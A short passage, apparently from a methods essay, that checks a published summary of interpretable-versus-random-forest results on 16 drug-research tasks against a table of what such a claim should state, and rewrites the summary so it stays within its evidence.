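Garouani and colleagues summarize the drug-research results by writing that "adopting an interpretable model incurs a limited predictive penalty". The table lists what such a claim should include and what their summary of the study includes.

| A claim should state | Drug-research summary |
|---|---|
| The property | Transparent form, such as a decision tree or list |
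| The measure and its cut-off | The type of method, with no limit on size |
| The audience | None |
| The baseline | Random forests, the most accurate ensembles |
| The cost and its unit | Less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC, on average |
| The tasks | 16 classification tasks from drug research |
| How much the result varies | No range across tasks |

The sentence would be limited to this evidence if it read, "On 16 drug-research tasks, the accuracy of Chipper's decision lists was on average less than 5% below that of random forests, and their AUC was less than 0.1 lower." A chemist could compare that result with one from another study of decision lists and random forests, but would still need to know how long the lists were.
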